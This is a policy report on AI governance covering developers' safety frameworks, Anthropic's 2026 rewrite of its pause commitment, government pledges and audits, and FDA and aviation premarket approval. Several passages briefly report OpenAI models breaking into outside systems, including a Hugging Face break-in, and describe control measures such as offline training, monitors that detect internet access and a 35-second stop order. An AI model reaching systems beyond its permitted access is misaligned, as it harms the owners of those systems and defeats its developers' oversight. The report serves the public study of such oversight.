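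Some companies judge their risk relative to competitors. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly admit to the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are better than none, but companies could still each lower their standards because the others have, until they all accept a risk they would have rejected at the start.

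Independent oversight is scarce. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An independent auditor with access to the company could have determined which account was correct.

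SaferAI also found that most companies had no process for discovering kinds of risk that were not already on their lists. For loss of control over AI, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than protections they had. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies to improve their own practices than as a means for others to hold them accountable. The Astra case fits that conclusion fairly well, since the framework guided OpenAI's staff but outsiders had to rely on the company's own account.

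### What frameworks and ISO standards could borrow from each other

Several of these gaps are familiar problems in older industries, and standards bodies have written procedures for them. Ziosi and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with risk management standards, including ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation; ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI; and ISO 14971, for medical devices. Three of the authors worked at SaferAI, so the comparison is not a fully independent second opinion.

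Like NIST's guidance, the standards combine a harm's severity with its likelihood. An organisation compares the result, before and after adding safeguards, with a limit it set in advance. For example, a developer might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. If its analysts put the chance at 1 in 1,000 without safeguards, the safeguards would have to prevent at least nine in ten such attacks, and outsiders could debate whether they did. Developers' safety frameworks tend to skip these steps and choose safeguards directly from what a model can do. SaferAI found no developer that published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios.

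Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers explain why they chose each threshold, link it to severity and likelihood, and use several methods of analysis, not just model tests. Developers should also define the possible decisions in advance, such as going ahead, adding safeguards, withholding a model or stopping development. The standards also separate the managers responsible for a risk from the people who oversee those managers, and require adequate resources. Most frameworks are vague about resources or do not mention them.

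Standards committees could also learn from company frameworks. Their documents are often abstract, and they wrote the main ones before general-purpose models became important. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Some frameworks include channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general risk standards do not explicitly address, and testing by outside experts, which those standards rarely include. Frameworks also name specific dangers and link them to specific tests, while a standard such as ISO 31000 leaves each organisation to identify the dangers itself.

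A combined standard would probably improve governance fastest, because companies can already copy roles and audits from other industries. Estimating risks is harder. In SaferAI's study, even the best practices scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% on governance.

### The revisions of 2026

Anthropic made the most disputed change on 24 February 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. In the first version, from 2023, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, describes that promise and the substantial rewrite. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to meet the strictest safeguards even if its competitors do not. Those safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry,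 and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. The company thinks the best solution is for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and judge their safety arguments.

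Anthropic has replaced the old promise with more disclosure. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, though these are "not hard commitments". The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

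Anthropic still promises to delay in one case. If it develops a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Stelling and colleagues, writing about frameworks in general, made a good argument against competitor-based reasoning. If several companies measure their own risk against their rivals', standards can fall across the industry. Every developer can say that a pause would only help the others, and each can be right about its own position while the total risk keeps growing. Anthropic may well be right about what a lone pause would achieve, but its old promise was valuable precisely because it would have applied even when keeping it put Anthropic at a disadvantage.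 Outsiders could also easily check whether Anthropic had stopped, whereas now they must judge whether its published reasoning is convincing.

Later versions fixed some of these problems. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause in any circumstances, and gave the trust power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Without such a request, a full external review is required only if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information important for judging the risk. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound.

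OpenAI, by contrast, moved towards tighter control of models it had not released. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing with the models' abilities, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing document. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify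 the practice.

OpenAI announced more concrete changes on 18 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

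In 2025, ailabwatch warned that OpenAI's plans for controlling misaligned models inside the company were inadequate, and the Hugging Face break-in partly supported that warning. The November controls partly address it. An inspector with access to OpenAI's systems could verify the 35-second figure, unlike a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. However, except when the stop is automatic, OpenAI still decides when to order one.

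## Pledges to governments and how far they have been kept

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its board agrees. If it ignores a pledge to a government, the government might object, but only if somebody checks whether the pledge was kept. Researchers have checked the oldest of the major pledges, the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

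*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, eight that signed that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Because the White House had not specified what would count as keeping any of the eight commitments, the paper split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. One of the four indicators for the commitment on societal risks, for example, is whether the company takes steps to protect children.

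A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Otherwise it got zero. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

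The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM got 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI got about 37%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Scores also varied widely between commitments:

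| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Societal risks | Support safety research, privacy and child protection | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
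| Society's greatest challenges | Support beneficial uses, training and public understanding | 3 | 35% |
| Red-teaming | Have testers try to make models misbehave | 3 | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased models from theft and leaks | 3 | 17% or 23% |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment because they score Palantir at 0% in their text but 100% in their score table. This commitment has the lowest average either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points.

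The watermarking score overstates how well the companies did, because Wang and colleagues gave full marks to the eight of 16 that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The other eight still averaged 84%, higher than the companies' average on any other commitment. All 16 also got a point for belonging to a forum on AI safety, because membership in a consortium run by a US government institute was enough to qualify. A company that made only text models could therefore start with five of the 30 points.

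The overall percentages also don't reflect how much each promise matters. Each indicator counts equally, so a company that did nothing to protect its model weights would lose only three points, while public reporting is worth seven. For someone worried about theft of a dangerous model, the security scores are much more useful than the totals.

### Missing evidence and broken promises

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which can happen for innocent reasons. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish how they were meeting them. A company with an excellent programme for catching disloyal employees may keep the details private because they could help those employees avoid detection. Other information may belong partly to a government or another company, whose consent would be needed to release it. The researchers may also have missed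 documents that were hard to find on companies' websites or had been removed from them.

The July 2023 version of the promises applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry at that time, but Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model. A company with a weaker flagship could argue that some of the commitments did not yet apply to it.

Unlike with the other commitments, the companies promised to publish their public reporting, so missing evidence comes close to showing a breach. The average company earned only 64% of the seven points available, with Anthropic earning all seven and Apple one. This is probably the study's best evidence that companies fell short, although it is little help in judging whether they kept the promises they could keep in private.

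A point does not prove good conduct either, because Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even where other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the child protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies also judged themselves generously. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, as evidence that it had kept the commitment on third-party reporting. It did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so the researchers gave it no point.

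The study also can't show that the pledge changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, even though both had at least 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to attract customers, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, which has less commercial appeal.

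Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report publicly on their progress, perhaps after six months. They also want different pledges for different kinds of company, since a pledge to guard model weights makes little sense for a firm that mostly uses other companies' models. These changes seem achievable without making the pledges compulsory.

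### The Seoul commitments and similar pledges

Evidence on the 2024 Seoul commitments is patchier, but one promise is fairly easy to check: signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. SaferAI's later study of twelve frameworks included ten of the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. It did not include IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. Their absence is a reason to look further but does not prove a breach, because any of them could have published a framework that SaferAI did not assess. The study also does not establish which of the ten met the deadline.

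The companies did less well on the content of their frameworks. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI assessed defined the company's risk tolerance well, although the Seoul signatories had promised to set a limit on risk. xAI's failure to publish an evaluation report for Grok 4 also seems inconsistent with the Seoul commitment to transparency.

The most important Seoul promise is to hold back any model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. Outsiders can hardly check whether companies keep it, because the companies set the thresholds and run most of the tests. Anthropic arguably weakened its commitment in February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but it published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. Because the terms are so flexible, a company would have to behave quite badly before anyone could show that it had violated them.

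The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security and the Dumfries House Principles are similar, more recent pledges. As pledges multiply, it gets harder to track who has promised what. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments under several pledges and matches them to its actions. The page presents Anthropic's own view of its compliance, but it makes specific claims that critics can test.

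### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the US government tried another voluntary arrangement, in which officials themselves would examine models before release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for developers who wanted to take part.

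The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Only cyber capabilities matter, so a model that is dangerous solely because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access, subject to confidentiality and security rules. The two sides can also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

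The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners. News reports have often described this as 30 days before public release, which is slightly wrong. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 31 October and to the public on 30 November, officials could have access from 1 October, two months before the public. But the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days of access and still comply.

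The order also rules out using this scheme as a basis for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still create such a requirement by law. Under the order alone, officials who found a serious problem on day 20 could warn the developer but could not stop the release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, warns that the review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in government systems could make those systems a target. But the review could catch some dangers earlier, and officials may have intelligence about attackers that a company lacks.

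It is doubtful that developers can really refuse. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, describes two government interventions soon after the order. In mid-June the Commerce Department used an export control directive to make Anthropic take two of its most powerful models offline. Later that month OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. After seeing this happen to a competitor, a developer may well volunteer for a review it would otherwise have declined.

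### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that the framework was unclassified but its tests and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials discussed the framework with more than ten companies, and according to 高 only those companies would learn the details.

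Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported one detail of the plan, an exemption for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The most capable models are usually closed, so the exemption may make little difference at first. But a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, so a check before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

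Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had urged the White House to publish its AI framework. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued four government bodies on 1 September to enforce a freedom of information request. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on the group's behalf that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. This claim comes from a litigant, and the scheme is voluntary on paper, but the June interventions make the claim more plausible.

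The government answered the request on 30 October by withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that the government had to provide. One record is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under a national security exemption that protects classified information, so either the framework's status had changed since August or the earlier description of it was incomplete.

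Of the 30 records in the index, 28 are messages to AI developers about the trusted partners that officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. So the government was approving early users while it was still writing the rules, and it kept approving them until at least mid-September.

The framework was still secret on 6 November, when Bot Mutiny published its summary. By then, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. There has been no sign of the framework's release since. The tests may need to stay classified, because a detailed list of hacking tasks could help attackers or let developers train models to do well on them. There seems to be less reason to hide which companies take part or what they have agreed to do. Without that information, outsiders can't make even the limited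 kind of check that Wang and colleagues made on the 2023 commitments.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House listed as SpaceX in December) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. The accord is public but only a page long. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not sign it.

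Duball and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describe what the companies agreed to do. There are four commitments:

1. Adopt technical controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. Give an internal team enough authority to prevent models from hacking or otherwise misusing computer systems.
3. Bring in outside evaluators to assess the company's controls.
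4. Have an independent committee of the board review the company's progress.

The White House announced no way to enforce these pledges. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but he was talking about harmful uses of AI, not companies that fail to appoint an auditor. A company that lied about its compliance might be liable under existing law.

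The original accord had no dates either. On 3 December the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out from a White House statement:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
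| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The last item is weaker than the others because a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has still kept its word. The timetable also has no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

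### Is the accord a useful start?

Even the signatories presented the accord as incomplete. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has pressed for slower development, said something similar. Basu notes that the accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so it does not commit the companies or the government to permanent self-regulation.

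There is a reasonable case for the accord on those terms. Its commitments address two of the worst gaps in the companies' own frameworks, the scarcity of internal oversight and outside checks. Rivals who agree to the same dates also have less reason to fear that safety work will put them at a disadvantage. The December timetable is easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments. By February, journalists should be able to ask each company who its auditor is and when its board committee met, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

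The main objection is that "hire an external auditor" is too vague. Neither the accord nor the timetable defines what makes an auditor independent, so a company could choose a firm that already earns large consulting fees from it, or replace an auditor who was too critical. The scope of the audit is equally undefined. One auditor might spend months testing whether a model can escape from its test environment, while another might confirm in an afternoon that the company has an internal safety team. Either audit would satisfy the December deadline, and the timetable does not require auditors to publish their findings.

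Companies also pay the firms that certify them under ISO/IEC 42001, but accreditation bodies oversee many of those certifiers, and the accord has no equivalent oversight. Standards for auditing frontier models are less developed than those for auditing management systems, so the White House had no finished set of rules to copy. It could still have barred auditors with other business ties to the developer, since that would not have required new scientific work.

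Some critics think better audits would not be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre at Harvard University, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the competition between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. Unlike Pascal's centre, firms that sell audits have a commercial interest in stricter requirements, so their criticism of the accord deserves more caution, even where the argument is sound.

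On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. This supports the critics on one point, because by that account OpenAI staff noticed the danger but could not make the company act. Another internal team would probably have the same problem unless it could delay a test or a release. An outside auditor would help more if it reported directly to the board committee and could see the warnings that executives had rejected. The timetable allows companies to set up their audits this way but does not require it.

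## Rules that require approval before use in medicine and aviation

The maker of an airliner or of software that reads X-rays has to satisfy a government agency before it can sell the product, whereas OpenAI didn't need anyone else's approval to release Astra.

### When software becomes a medical device

Suppose a company has trained a model to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and wants to sell it to American hospitals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over software only if it is a medical device, which depends mainly on the use its maker intends. Software that analyses images of the retina is a device if it is intended to detect eye disease, but not if it is intended to control entry to a building. The X-ray model is intended to help diagnose patients, so it is a device.

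In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), they include programs for hospital administration, healthy living and patient records, and some that advise doctors. None of these exemptions covers the X-ray company's software, because the one for advice to doctors excludes software that analyses medical images.

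The FDA then sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and has put most AI devices in Class II. Which regulation applies also depends on what exactly the company claims its software does. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* lists separate regulations for software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, software that analyses images and software that helps diagnose suspected cancers. The FDA treats detection and diagnosis as different functions because testing whether software finds a suspicious spot does not show whether it can tell what the spot is.

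### Three routes to market

A company with a Class II device normally uses the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (the predicate) in intended use, technology and performance. The X-ray company might run its model on 500 stored X-rays that radiologists have labelled. If 200 of them show a collapsed lung and the model flags 188, its sensitivity is 94%. If it wrongly flags 21 of the other 300, its specificity is 93%. The FDA would compare these figures with the predicate's and check whether the X-rays came from a realistic mix of patients, hospitals and machines.

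The company usually does not have to test the model on patients in a working hospital. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the agency's list in 2025, or 96%, took this route. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) object in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. If nobody showed that the first product helped patients, a long line of equivalent products can reach hospitals without that evidence.

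When no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can file a De Novo request. It must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, with whatever laboratory and clinical evidence the risks require. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type with its own conditions, and competitors can use the first product as their predicate. Viz.ai's stroke-alert software went through De Novo in 2018, so later programs that flag urgent scans could use the 510(k) route.

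Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding of the routes. The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and a comparison with an older product is not enough. Few AI devices have needed premarket approval. The FDA can also reclassify a type of device. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms needed premarket approval until 2020, when the agency moved it to Class II.

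### How the FDA uses voluntary standards

The X-ray company has to satisfy binding rules, but many of the methods it uses to do so come from voluntary standards. The FDA keeps a public list of consensus standards that it recognises in whole or in part. A company that follows one can submit a declaration of conformity in place of some of the supporting data it would otherwise have to send. The list includes IEC 62304, on developing medical software, and the device risk management standard ISO 14971, which Ziosi and colleagues compared with developers' safety frameworks. The company can use a different method if it can justify the choice.

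A declaration covers only the subject of the standard. Even good evidence that the company followed IEC 62304 doesn't show that its model finds collapsed lungs, so the FDA still needs the test results. The agency decides whether the whole submission is good enough, whereas an organisation certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may never have to show its results to a regulator.

Many AI devices also use DICOM, a standard format for storing and sending medical images. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 559 of 903 devices conformed to it. Companies had recalled 3.6% of those devices, compared with 6.7% of devices with no information on DICOM. This is weak evidence that the standard prevents recalls, because DICOM does not set a level of diagnostic accuracy and devices that handle no images do not need it.

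The FDA can also make a voluntary standard compulsory. Since February 2026 its quality rules for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485, a management-system standard for medical devices. A company that ignores the relevant requirements now breaks federal law. A private certificate does not exempt a company from FDA inspection.

### Updating a model after clearance

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If a manufacturer makes a significant change, it generally has to submit the device again. This process suits devices that rarely change, such as surgical clamps, better than AI models that a manufacturer could improve every month.

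In 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes and how it will make and test them in its original submission, and the FDA reviews the plan with the device. Final FDA guidance from August 2025 recommends what to include in a plan for an AI device, including an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks.

For example, the X-ray company might expect hospitals to buy a new portable scanner that produces grainier images. Its plan could allow it to retrain the model on those images, test the new version on 500 fresh X-rays from at least three hospitals, and release it only if sensitivity stays at 94% or higher on the old machines and reaches 92% on the new one. If the model passes, the company records the results, tells users about the change and releases the update without a new submission. The company cannot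 use the plan to release a model that misses either threshold or to add a feature for finding broken ribs.

OpenAI and Anthropic can revise the conditions in their safety frameworks, but the X-ray company cannot lower its 94% limit after a bad result without going back to the FDA. The plan still relies on the company to run the tests honestly, and the FDA might not see the records until an inspection.

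### What the FDA exempts

In January the FDA (2026) reissued its guidance on software that advises doctors. Such software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
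4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not mainly rely on the software.

The FDA thinks software for urgent decisions fails the last condition because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check its suggestions. People also tend to trust an automated suggestion more when they are in a hurry.

The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law itself has not changed, so the FDA could withdraw this policy without asking Congress.

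Under updated FDA guidance, a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a recommended diagnosis can now avoid FDA regulation. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes a specialist who says the program would have been regulated under the previous version. The FDA would still regulate the program if it analyzed the X-ray itself. A hospital could therefore analyze X-rays with a model the FDA has reviewed and draft the reports with a language model the FDA has not reviewed.

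The guidance also gives software that helps a professional prepare discharge papers as an example of software that is not a device. The hospital that wanted a language model to draft discharge letters would probably not need the FDA's permission, as long as a clinician checked them. The remaining safeguards would then be NIST's voluntary guidance, the hospital's own caution and the threat of a negligence claim.

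Lawyers differ on how much has changed. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes a "significant shift" and notes that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the next day. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) adds that the agency will pay less attention to wellness products that measure things such as blood glucose. But Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA kept its overall approach to decision-support software. Covington seems right about X-ray models, for which little changed. The guidance probably matters more for language models, because they mostly work with text.

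On 1 April 2026, the FDA also refused to go further and exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, had asked for the exemption in October 2025. Under its proposal, companies would have had to monitor their products after release and train the people who used them. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the FDA received more than 45 comments, and according to Carey most of them opposed the idea.

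The FDA's reasons are a good defence of review before release. Over several years, it had put every successful application for one type of detection software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of these applications came from companies that already had a similar product on the market, so experience had not made them reliable testers. The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice errors. A doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether a spot flagged on a mammogram is a false alarm. The agency is assessing its own usefulness here, and a hold does not prove that a device was dangerous, but the petition would have removed the check that found these problems.

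### Recalls and clinical testing

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and 76% were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list had 1,451 entries a year earlier. The total is approximate because the FDA identifies the devices mainly from AI-related terms in public summaries. The list does not show how many hospitals use each device.

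Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. The FDA can inspect the company and go to court to stop sales or seize products. In a recall, the company corrects a device or removes it from use, so a software recall may involve only a patch. Companies start most recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one.

Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 and found that companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those with no information on whether a study was done.

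The difference is much less certain once the researchers account for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimate a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without. The plausible ranges, about 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, largely overlap. Whether the device includes hardware matters more. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone programs like the X-ray model. The sample comes only from the US list, and its 43 recalls are too few to separate many possible causes.

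*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 950 devices, found a stronger link. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The study counted 182 recall events affecting 60 devices. About 43% of the events happened within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Because this percentage is based on events, a device with several recalls counts several times. Nearly 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year. The study relied on public reports of validation and missed software fixes that companies did not label as recalls.

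Recalls are a limited measure of safety because a low recall rate could mean that the devices work well or that nobody is checking them closely enough. If an X-ray model misses a collapsed lung and the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may never trace the mistake to the software.

Evidence that patients benefit is scarcer still. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or return to hospital. Their search would have missed unregistered studies and companies' private tests, and they had no comparison group of ordinary devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of evidence and found clinical performance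 studies for about half of the devices it examined. Most of those studies used existing data, and only 2% involved randomised trials.

FDA clearance is decent evidence that a device did about as well in tests as an accepted predecessor, but it rarely shows that patients live longer. Premarket review is still better than none. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Epic sold the model without FDA clearance, so its poor performance is a better argument for wider review than for the view that review does not work.

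Lee and colleagues suggest temporary clearances that would lapse unless the company produced confirming data. Congress has ordered the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release.

The FDA has not yet adapted its methods to generative AI. It had not authorised any device that uses the technology by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In August the agency asked for comments on how to regulate such devices. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes one option, which is to test a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm it clinically. The FDA plans to publish draft guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Whether the rules cover health advice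 from a general chatbot is a separate question.

### Aircraft certification and learned software

An aircraft manufacturer needs approval of its design, called a type certificate, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. The agency and the manufacturer agree on which rules apply and which analyses, laboratory tests and test flights will show that the design meets them. The FAA delegates some of this work to manufacturers, including Boeing. If a design has a feature that the rules do not cover, the agency can write special conditions for it.

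For large aeroplanes, the regulators set safety targets according to how bad a failure would be. The rarer a failure has to be, the more evidence the manufacturer needs:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
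| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year should therefore suffer a particular catastrophic failure no more than about once a century.

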